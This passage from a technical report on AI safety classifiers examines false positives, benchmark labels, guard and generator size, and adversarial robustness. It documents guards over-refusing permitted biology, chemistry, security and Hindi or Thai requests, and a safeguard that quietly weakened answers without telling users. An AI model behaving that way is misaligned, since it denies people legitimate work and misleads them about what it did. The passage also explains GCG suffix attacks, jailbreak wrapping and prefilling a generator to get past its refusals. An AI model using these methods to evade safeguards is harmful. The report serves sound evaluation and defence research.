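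Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Their chemical-weapons guards wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level questions. They think the guards lacked the knowledge to judge advanced chemistry, and larger guards made fewer of these mistakes. In 1,000 real user conversations about chemistry from WildChat, the main model refused 3.6% by itself and the guards blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic.

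The 2026 system may have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their probe and the separate guards to the same flagging rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guards did.

### Biologists and security researchers in 2026

Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a very cautious guard. Silicon Canals describes tests by journalists in which questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms all went to the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the guard fired on practically the first message of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

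An anonymous tester put numbers on the problem in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects, before Anthropic loosened the biology guard in August:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
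| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards. The difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance. The tester stresses that the guard blocked school biology more often than virology, but that difference could easily be chance, with 15 questions in each subject.

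Security specialists had trouble too, although the guard let through every exam question on computer security. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that routine defensive terms, such as CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws), often triggered the switch to the weaker model. The guard may have responded more to practical work than to textbook questions. The same practitioner cited a false-positive rate of about 5% for Fable 5. However, according to SecurityBuzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers*, 5% was the share of sessions in which the safeguards fired, rightly or wrongly, so a security team can't use it to predict how often the guard will interrupt their own work.

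Many of these refusals were deliberate. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because building a more precise guard first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Even after the August update, the guard diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company offers vetted life scientists access to some of its models with looser safeguards.

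A refusal can be unwelcome even when the guard has made no error. If the policy forbids toxicology, a guard that blocks a toxicologist has applied it correctly, and only changing the policy or giving the toxicologist special access would help. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to do that might look the same whether it came from a pharmacologist or a poisoner.

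Sometimes nobody can tell whether a refusal was a mistake. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises several cases in which Anthropic stopped scientists whose research could have helped a weapons programme. The company could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate.

Users can't report a safeguard's mistakes if they don't know it has acted. Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for gaps, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company said it had made the wrong trade-off and apologised.

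Even visible guards can distort tests of the main model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

### Boundary errors and baseline errors

*HaloGuard 1.0* separates false positives into two kinds. Boundary errors are refusals of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as questions about treating eating disorders or analysing malware to defend against it. Baseline errors are refusals of everyday requests that aren't near any rule, and may be triggered by an angry tone, odd formatting or a violent word in an innocent sentence. The training data includes near-boundary examples to reduce the first kind and ordinary examples to reduce the second.

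Many guards still flag harmless prompts because of certain words in them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard (from the Allen Institute for AI) and IBM's Granite flagged more of the prompts as the number of such words rose. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none.

Llama Guard 3 and 4 wrongly flagged only 5.2% and 6.8% of another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard wrongly flagged more of them, although both beat the Llama guards on benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless prompts. A developer who chose by the mixed benchmarks alone would get a guard that blocks more harmless prompts of this kind.

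Guards can also flag harmless prompts because they are in an unfamiliar language. An early version of HaloGuard flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. Even after its developers translated harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, the smaller released version wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger version did only slightly better.

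HaloGuard's developers compare these rates with 4.3% for English, but that figure comes from different benchmarks. On the same test, the guard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and 22.5% of harmless Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. The problem is therefore concentrated in a few languages. These may be only Hindi and Thai, since the reported average of 23.9% matches an average over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test that includes no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages.

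The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in those two groups, where such examples made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data. But the guard did far better on Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and on European languages and Hebrew (26.7%), where the share was even lower. Something else must be at least partly responsible, such as the quality of the translations or how well the underlying model knew the languages.

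### What a benchmark score measures

A public benchmark tests a guard against the policy of whoever labelled the data, which may differ from the guard's own. Anthropic's chemical-weapons guard should let through a request for help with a conventional bomb, but a general safety benchmark would count that as a miss. HaloGuard gives a score near zero to a user who only swears at the chatbot, because an insult doesn't ask for anything harmful, and a benchmark for toxic language would count that as an error too.

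Partly for this reason, guard rankings can reverse from one dataset to the next. In HaloGuard's comparison, Google's ShieldGemma beat the largest Qwen3Guard by about 12 F1 points on OpenAI's moderation data but trailed it by 43 points on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

Labels can also be wrong under any sensible policy. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their guards' apparent errors on English benchmarks against their own constitution and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful. Examples include a request for 20 ways to say "I hate you" and one for a plan for world domination. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3.

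The examples are convincing, but the corrected scores probably overstate the guard's performance. The developers applied their own policy and reviewed only the cases where the guard disagreed with the label. Suppose ten harmless jokes are labeled "harmful", and the guard passes seven and flags three. The developers would review the seven and count them as correct answers. They wouldn't review the other three, because the guard agreed with the label, so these false positives would still count as successes.

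In the same review, wrong labels explained a much smaller share of the guard's apparent false positives, only 3%. The developers accept nearly all the rest as real mistakes.

Wrong labels seem to do less damage in training, at least when they are random. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a guard with 395 million weights lost only 0.81 F1 points for every 10% of training labels flipped at random. A dataset that consistently labels jokes as harmful may do more damage, because the guard can learn to treat jokes as harmful.

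### Practising on the benchmark's own sources

Some guards also train on material from the same sources as the tests. HaloGuard's developers used 49,550 records from WildGuard's dataset, 30,006 from Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 and 5,082 from ToxicChat to give their synthetic prompts a realistic style and to supply difficult examples. They used only the parts published for training, so the test prompts shouldn't have been in the guard's training data. The guard could still have learned the phrasing typical of those datasets and what their labellers counted as harmful.

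The larger HaloGuard has its biggest leads over rival guards on ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuard's test set (7.3 points), which fits that concern. But it also leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation data, which isn't among its listed sources, and it trails Qwen3Guard on the first version of Aegis, which is one of them. Familiarity may explain some of its advantage but not all of it.

Tests on new prompts suggest that the problem is widespread. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guards from seven organisations and found performance drops of up to 57.2% on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. The new prompts may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the guards were trained on the benchmarks.

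*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. The paper attributes the gap to memorisation. Policy mismatch is another possible cause, because the detector is meant to catch prompt injections, and a plainly worded harmful request isn't one.

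Independent comparisons avoid the bias of developers testing their own products. In September 2026, *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four guards with general language models on the same prompts:

| Model | Harmless cases wrongly flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
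| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The general models wrongly flagged far more than any guard, which supports the case for trained guards. The comparison may favor the guards somewhat, since some had trained on data from the benchmarks. ShieldGemma had a low false-positive rate but missed half of the harmful cases. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, and found that some blocked large amounts of safe content. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced guards, wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of harmful ones. A developer cannot tell from either test how a guard would perform with their own users.

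Developers can compare guards more usefully by choosing the false-positive rate they will accept and measuring how much harmful content each guard catches at that rate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* recommends this over F1 because companies run guards at low false-positive rates. The harmless prompts used to set the rate should come from the product's own users. Results should be reported separately for groups such as chemists or Hindi speakers, because an overall average would hide how often the guard blocks them by mistake.

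## Does a larger guard do better?

The fairest way to test whether size helps is also to fix the false-positive rate and compare how much harmful content each guard catches. Anthropic did this, and its larger guards caught more jailbreaks. Developers of open guards mostly compare average F1 scores, and on those a guard with 0.8 billion weights can beat one with 27 billion. These results can both be true because the metrics are different and guards from different companies differ in much more than size.

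### Five sizes with the same training data

Sharma and colleagues trained input and output guards from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of training data for each. They left out examples longer than 100,000 tokens. At a fixed false-positive rate, the share of jailbreaks caught rose consistently with model size.

Larger input guards also lost less performance than small ones when attacks used techniques missing from the training data. This is valuable in practice because attackers keep looking for new techniques.

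The output guards did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones, and Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The techniques were new to the input guard, which reads the prompt, but the main model's answers could still resemble those the output guard had trained on. Some of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also made the main model answer badly, and strange answers may be easier to spot. The output results therefore don't show whether a larger guard does better on new attacks.

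Larger guards also generally made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry. The team's small production guards wrongly flagged about a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions. To compare guards of different sizes, the team set each one's threshold so that it caught 20% of jailbreaks, then counted the harmless chemistry questions it flagged. No company would deploy a guard that caught so few jailbreaks, so the test shows that larger guards tend to make fewer mistakes, but not how many they would make in service.

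In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained five input guards to detect requests for help with biological weapons, again using the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The four smaller guards cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the largest. They trained all five for one pass over the same set of roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful part of the test had about 4,000 disguised biology questions and 2,500 prompts that had worked on the main model in Anthropic's first bounty.

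The researchers scored each guard by its recall over a range of low false-positive rates. If R(α) is a guard's recall at false-positive rate α, the score is the area

A = ∫ R(10^u) du, with u running from −3 to −1

This measure covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, and the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The usual version weights all rates from 0 to 100% equally, so the range below 1% makes up only a hundredth of it. A guard could score high on that version and still be useless at any false-positive rate a company would accept.

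The largest guard did best, and the much smaller ones did far worse. Methods that reuse the main model's own computation use less compute. Of these, retraining only the last layer of the largest model roughly matched the 25% guard, and the better probes performed between the 2% and 9% guards.

Part of the gap may come from training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that the smaller models had trained on less data, in proportion to their number of weights. This presumably refers to pretraining, since all the guards trained on the same 70,000 prompts. The guards in Sharma and colleagues' experiment came from the same family, so the same limitation probably applies to them. A small model with much more pretraining, or one trained to imitate a larger model, might do better than these results suggest. The attackers in the bounty were working against different guards, so the test doesn't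 show how well any of these five would resist people trying to beat them.

At Anthropic, better training has sometimes mattered more than size. The prototype guards in the first bounty came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues later trained improved guards from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and ran them on a sample of the bounty's prompts. The Haiku guards let fewer attacks through and refused far less ordinary traffic. The attackers had not been targeting the Haiku guards, so the test may overstate their robustness, but that can't explain the drop in refusals.

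### Open guards of different sizes

HaloGuard, Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each come in several sizes. The table gives their F1 scores on the same seven sets of English prompts, with sizes in billions of weights. HaloGuard's scores come from *HaloGuard 1.0*, and the other two guards' scores come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Qwen3Guard labels some prompts "controversial", and its scores here count that label as harmful.

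| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8 | HaloGuard 4 | Qwen3Guard 0.6 | Qwen3Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard 8 | ShieldGemma 9 | ShieldGemma 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 70.3 | 69.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
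| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.6 | 57.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 87.7 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

Within each family, size makes little difference to the average score. HaloGuard gains 1.2 points with five times as many weights, and nearly half of that gain comes from the OpenAI moderation data. Qwen3Guard gains 1.5 points from a thirteenfold increase, and ShieldGemma loses 0.4 points when it triples in size. Some of these differences are probably noise. On WildGuardTest, for example, Qwen3Guard's score falls by 2.1 points from the smallest version to the middle one, then rises by 3.3 points from the middle one to the largest.

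*HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't make clear whether the larger version of HaloGuard misses fewer harmful prompts or flags fewer harmless ones, because it gives two sets of error rates. In one, the larger version flags fewer harmless prompts than the smaller version (3.5% compared with 4.3%) and misses about as many harmful ones. In the other, it misses fewer harmful prompts (7.7% compared with 9.5%) but flags slightly more harmless ones. The two sets may come from different thresholds for flagging a prompt.

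Changing which prompts count as harmful can affect a guard's score much more than using a larger model. On ToxicChat, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 65.1 when it treats "controversial" prompts as unsafe and 77.7 when it treats them as safe. The largest version reaches only 68.9 when it treats them as unsafe. But on Aegis, whose labels are stricter, treating these prompts as safe lowers the smallest version's F1 from 90.8 to 76.9.

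Size matters more on harder tasks. Lenin and colleagues collected Qwen3Guard's results for responses as well as prompts, both in English and across the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts:

| Task | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| English responses, complete | 81.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| English responses, token by token | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
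| Responses in 17 languages, complete | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |
| Responses in 17 languages, token by token | 70.6 | 75.5 | 75.8 |

Increasing the guard from 0.6 to 4 billion weights raises its score by less than one point on English prompts but by about four or five points on responses in 17 languages. To judge a response, the guard has to tell whether the text gives usable help as well as recognise a dangerous topic, and a very small model may not understand all the languages well enough to do that. Doubling the size to 8 billion adds at most 0.6 points on any of these tasks and sometimes lowers the score.

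ShieldGemma follows the same pattern. On prompts, the version with 27 billion weights does no better than the one with 9 billion, but on English responses it scores about three points higher (65.6 compared with 62.3). Both score far below a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion weights.

### When the smaller guard wins

In some tests, the smaller version of a guard did better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that ShieldGemma was 62.4% accurate with 2 billion weights and 54.7% accurate with 9 billion. Llama Guard 3 was 59.9% accurate with 1 billion weights and 48.4% accurate with 8 billion. The largest Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy of the ten guards, but its accuracy also dropped the most on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks.

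These differences are too large to ignore, but accuracy at a single threshold can't show whether the larger guards are worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. They may just flag fewer prompts of both kinds, in which case lowering their thresholds could remove the gap. There were also only 145 new prompts, so the results on them are less certain than those on the 1,300 public ones.

*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark not to be confused with the PolyGuard guards, describes a "stagnation" in the benefits of scale. IBM's Granite Guardian with 3 billion weights had a higher average F1 on the benchmark than the version with 5 billion. The paper suggests that a smaller guard trained on broad safety data may be the more efficient choice. Ilin and colleagues at Apple compared a model with 7 billion weights and one with 300 million on two public datasets before building their guard, and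 chose the smaller one.

*UniGuard* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. It further trains the three sizes of Qwen3Guard to handle forms of safety check they have not seen before. The version with 4 billion weights did slightly better than the smallest on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. The 8-billion version did not consistently beat the 4-billion one. The 4-billion version did much better than the Qwen3Guard model it started from, so the extra training helped far more than the extra weights did.

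### Why F1 can hide the benefit of size

A guard's size seems to make little difference to the open guards' scores, but it appears to matter in Anthropic's experiments. This is partly because F1 on a mixed benchmark changes slowly as a guard improves, whereas recall at a very low false-positive rate can change quickly.

A simple model makes this easier to see. Suppose that a guard's scores for harmless texts form a bell curve, and its scores for harmful texts form another of the same width, centred d standard deviations higher. A better guard has a larger d. If half the test set is harmful and the threshold lies midway between the two curves, then precision, recall and F1 are all equal to

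F1 = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the developer instead sets the threshold so that the guard flags only 0.1% of harmless texts, the threshold has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average, and

recall = Φ(d − 3.09)

The first two rows of this table use HaloGuard's average F1 scores at its two sizes. The recall figures are this model's predictions, not measurements.

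| F1 on a balanced test | Distance d | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90.9 | 2.67 | 34% |
| 92.1 | 2.82 | 40% |
| 97.0 | 3.76 | 75% |
| 99.0 | 4.65 | 94% |

In this model, a gain of 1.2 points in F1 corresponds to a gain of about six points in recall at the strict threshold. A guard with an F1 score of 97 misses four times as many harmful texts as one with a score of 99 when both must keep false positives to 0.1%. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and attackers deliberately look for texts that score low. But a small difference in F1 can still correspond to a much larger difference in recall at a strict threshold, because F1 mostly reflects performance at a threshold that would flag too many of a large company's users. HaloGuard's smaller version flagged 4.3% of harmless benchmark prompts, while Anthropic calibrated several of its guards to flag 0.1% of ordinary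 chats.

Benchmarks also limit how much better a larger guard can score. HaloGuard's smaller version already scores 100 on SimpleSafetyTests and 98.7 on HarmBench, so a larger version can hardly improve on those scores. On benchmarks with many wrong labels, even a perfect guard would lose points.

Comparisons between families don't isolate the effect of size, because the guards also differ in their training data, their policies and the models they started from. ShieldGemma dates from 2024, while Astroware built HaloGuard on Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. Astroware also trained it on more than a million examples, some from the same sources as the benchmarks. HaloGuard's lead of 21 points over a guard more than 30 times its size is good evidence that newer models and better data can outweigh size, but it isn't evidence that a larger HaloGuard would do no better.

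Corrective training brought HaloGuard 2.0 level with the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3Guard on English responses, without adding to its 0.8 billion weights. Lenin and colleagues have not yet trained a larger version, so nobody knows whether the gains from size and corrective training would combine.

### Size and adversarial training

None of these benchmarks includes an attacker who adjusts each text until the guard gets it wrong. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers under that kind of attack. It first appeared in 2024 and used older models, but its range of model sizes still makes it unusually useful. One of its two model families, Pythia, has ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights as classifiers. All ten had the same pretraining data, which avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's comparisons.

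The team fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a simple task, such as detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, or picking the less harmful of two chatbot answers. They then attacked the classifiers by adding a short string of tokens to the end of each text. The strongest attack, GCG, uses the classifier's internal calculations to choose which token to replace, and repeats this until the classifier changes its answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had labeled the original text correctly.

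Larger classifiers were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion weights made the attack more successful. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference to robustness. Results for the second model family, Qwen2.5, were just as mixed. Accuracy before the attack did little to predict these differences. On spam, it was at least 98% for the smallest Pythia model and at least 99% for the largest.

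Adversarial training made a much bigger difference. In each round, the researchers attacked a classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

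Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computing power in total because each round used more. A guard developer may care more about the number of examples than computing power, since new jailbreaks from skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. When outsiders find a new technique, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, a larger guard might need fewer examples of it to learn to catch others. Howe and colleagues did not test this with real jailbreaks.

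The researchers tested how well the training carried over to other attacks. Classifiers of all sizes that had trained against GCG also resisted a weaker attack, BEAST. When they moved the hostile string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted reliably. A larger guard can therefore cope with a somewhat different attack, but its developer still has to look for kinds of attack that the training data doesn't cover.

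The attackers still had an advantage overall. At any given model size, if the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by using less than twice as much as before. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that attacking could eventually take more computing power than defending if the trend continued. The comparison doesn't account for the fact that the defender only has to train the model once, while a GCG attacker has to work out a new string for each text. But attackers who find a universal jailbreak can reuse it.

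GCG also requires access to the classifier's weights, which is realistic for guards that anyone can download but not for Anthropic's.

Later results for chatbots suggest that size helps most in combination with safety training. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models with harmful requests, first plainly worded and then wrapped in jailbreaks. The wrapped requests succeeded 70.8% of the time against a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, 51.2% against one with 7 billion and 12.6% against one with 72 billion. Howe and colleagues had seen a similar trend in Qwen2.5 chatbots, which had gone through safety training, but size had not reliably helped Qwen2.5 classifiers without that training.

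In the 2026 test, plain requests greatly understated how vulnerable even the largest models were. Wrapping a request multiplied its odds of success by roughly 7 to 20 at every model size. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 12.6%. The test covered main models rather than guards, so these figures don't predict how often a guard of the same size would fail.

### When a larger guard is worth it

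For common harms in English, the evidence favours a small guard with good training data. Open guards with fewer than a billion weights already perform well on public benchmarks, and going beyond 4 billion has raised scores by at most about half a point on average. A developer who wants a better score on such harms would probably gain more from training the guard on examples of its own mistakes than from making it larger.

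A larger guard is easier to justify when the content is technical or when skilled attackers have strong reasons to get through. Telling advanced chemistry from weapons work takes some knowledge of advanced chemistry, and Anthropic's larger guards made fewer mistakes of this kind. They also caught more jailbreaks with each increase in size, up to the largest size tested. The sensible size therefore depends on how much damage a missed request could do.

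The benefit of a larger guard is less clear in some languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, the larger version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, compared with 68.5% for the smaller one. In Southeast Asian languages, it wrongly flagged 52.6%, compared with 62.7%. But the larger version also missed more harmful prompts, 9.3% compared with 5.8% in Indic languages and 12.0% compared with 8.7% in Southeast Asian languages. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from flagging fewer prompts overall. HaloGuard's developers conclude that the guard needs better training examples in these languages more than it needs a larger model.

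A developer can test whether a larger guard does better by training two sizes on the same data and comparing them on attack techniques kept out of training, at the same false-positive rate. If the larger guard catches clearly more of the attacks, it may be worth the extra cost. If both guards fail on the same topics or in the same language, new training examples are likely to help more than a larger model.

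## Does a larger generator make a better guard?

No published study seems to have varied only the size of the generator (the model that writes the training examples) and measured the resulting guards. Sharma and colleagues varied the size of the guard, the amount of training data and the number of augmentations (changes such as translation and paraphrasing), but not the generator. Indirect evidence suggests that a small generator can be good enough for common harms in English. A larger one seems more likely to help with technical subjects and less common languages.

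### The closest test

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted a guard small enough to run on a phone. They trained DeBERTa, a language model with 435 million weights, on WildGuard's dataset plus synthetic examples. For the synthetic examples, one model wrote 100,000 one-sentence harmful prompts. Two others answered every prompt, one with a refusal and one with a harmful response, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the results. The team then tried different models as the prompt writer.

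The table gives the guard's average scores on four benchmarks. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision at every level of recall, so it doesn't depend on one threshold.

| Prompt writer | Weights (billions) | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, existing data only | – | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2 | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 7 | 0.734 | 0.821 |
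| Llama 2, fine-tuned on harmful examples | 7 | 0.739 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1, with alignment training | 8 | 0.735 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained checkpoint | 8 | 0.735 | 0.812 |

The smallest generator produced the best AUPRC, and F1 hardly changed. But the generators come from four companies and differ in much more than size. The largest is only four times the size of the smallest, and about two-thirds of Gemma's lead over Phi-3.5 comes from one benchmark, ToxicChat. A model with 2 billion weights can therefore write useful short prompts when a separate guard labels them, but we can't tell from this result what a model with hundreds of billions of weights would add.

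The guard's size affected AUPRC more than the choice of generator did. With Gemma's prompts, AUPRC rose from 0.759 for a guard with 71 million weights to 0.836 for the one with 435 million. Switching generators changed AUPRC by at most 0.024.

### Knowing the subject

A guard's generator is often given little more than a category name, so it has to supply the facts itself. Some errors in a chemical-weapons guard's harmful examples may not matter much, because the guard should flag a flawed nerve-agent recipe too. The harmless examples may need more expertise, because a generator limited to school chemistry can't write many harmless graduate-level questions, and a guard trained without such questions may flag them.

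Some evidence from outside safety fits this. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to write training data for ordinary language tasks. Larger generators gave better results on ChemProt, a test of finding relations between chemicals and proteins in text. On summarising scientific papers, results did not improve consistently as the generator got larger.

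The most careful test of generator size concerns pretraining. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models of the same three sizes rewrite web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers. They then trained about 200 models, each with a billion weights, on ordinary web text mixed with 0.5% to 20% rewritten text. Text from the 8-billion-weight generator consistently worked better than text from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator's question-and-answer text was only about as useful as the 8-billion model's, and its prose was consistently worse.

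This may not carry over to guards, because the web pages already contained the facts and the generator only had to reword them. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also found that gains from rewriting levelled off, with scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% for generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. It contrasts rewriting with methods in which the generator supplies the knowledge, where quality depends heavily on the generator's size. Kang and colleagues also measured how well the trained models predicted text, not how well they classified it. Their generators never had to write anything they had been trained to refuse, or to match a text to a label.

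A developer can make up for some missing knowledge by looking things up. Many of HaloGuard's harmless prompts about dangerous topics refer to real laws, court cases or datasets. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a check against search results found and corrected errors in about 3% of these references.

### Being willing to write harmful text

A generator may refuse to write about a subject it could cover well. When Lee and colleagues asked their generator for harmful prompts, it produced one in only 13% of 10,000 attempts. When they supplied the first few words of its reply and had it continue, the rate rose to 97%. At that rate, a developer would need about 103,000 attempts to collect 100,000 prompts, rather than about 770,000.

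When a generator refuses to write harmful examples, the wasted attempts are probably the smaller problem. A model is likely to refuse the most dangerous requests most often, so the training data could end up with the fewest examples of the harms that matter most. Filtering out the refusals keeps the labels clean but doesn't fill that gap. HaloGuard lost some harmful examples in every language to refusals, and for several African languages it used a model already known to translate sensitive content.

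A model's willingness to write the prompts depends more on its training than on its size. The Llama 2 model in the table was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and its prompts gave the best F1, though by a very small margin. The pretrained checkpoint of Llama 3.1 did no better than the version with alignment training. If developers can already get around refusals, using a model without alignment training seems to help little, at least for one-sentence prompts.

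Full harmful responses may be harder to get, and Lee and colleagues used a specially fine-tuned model to write them. A leading model that often refuses could be worse at this than a smaller helpful-only model.

### Writing varied and realistic examples

The amount and variety of the training data have clearer effects than the generator's size. Sharma and colleagues trained guards on progressively larger subsets of their data, and the guards trained on more data caught substantially more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate. In another experiment, they used only a quarter of the data and found that more kinds of augmentation generally helped, which suggests that variety is useful even without more text.

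Lee and colleagues also found that more synthetic data helped, but each increase between 20,000 and 100,000 prompts helped less than the one before. They suspect that the generator had begun producing similar prompts. The synthetic prompts still made the dataset much more varied. Clustering software found 65 groups of similar prompts in the original data and 332 after they were added.

*PSRT* (2025) reports an exception. Training its guards on 40,000 examples instead of 2,500 brought no significant benefit. But those guards had already learned to reason about safety, and this training taught them to reach a verdict faster. 2,500 examples may not be enough to teach a guard a new policy.

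A larger generator doesn't automatically write more varied text. HaloGuard's developers found that leading models tend to turn terse or slangy requests into clean, formal prose, so they had the translating model identify each prompt's tone before translating it, and then keep that tone. Generated prompts also tended to be longer than requested, so the developers adjusted the requested lengths. They added some kinds of variety without a language model, using an ordinary program to apply encodings, unusual spacing or reversed text to more than 210,000 records.

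The experiment at JPMorgan gives the best evidence that a better method can help without a larger model. Lakara and colleagues used one language model to write unsafe queries for the bank's two applications. A second model received a real query and a synthetic one, predicted which was real, and generated an explanation. A third used those explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, and the cycle repeated. The team compared this repeated cycle with a single pass through the generator, using the same number of examples and the same kind of guard.

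| Guard's task | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, full pipeline | Accuracy, single pass | Accuracy, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.86 | 0.92 | 92% | 95% |
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.66 | 73% | 76% |

On off-topic questions, the single-pass guard had almost the same macro F1 as a guard that flagged nothing. One likely reason is that the harmless training queries were all real and the unsafe ones all synthetic. A guard could do well in training by recognising machine-written text, which wouldn't help on test queries from real people. Making the synthetic queries more realistic weakens that shortcut. However, the test had only 200 off-topic queries, so a three-point difference in accuracy is just six queries.

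### Getting the labels right

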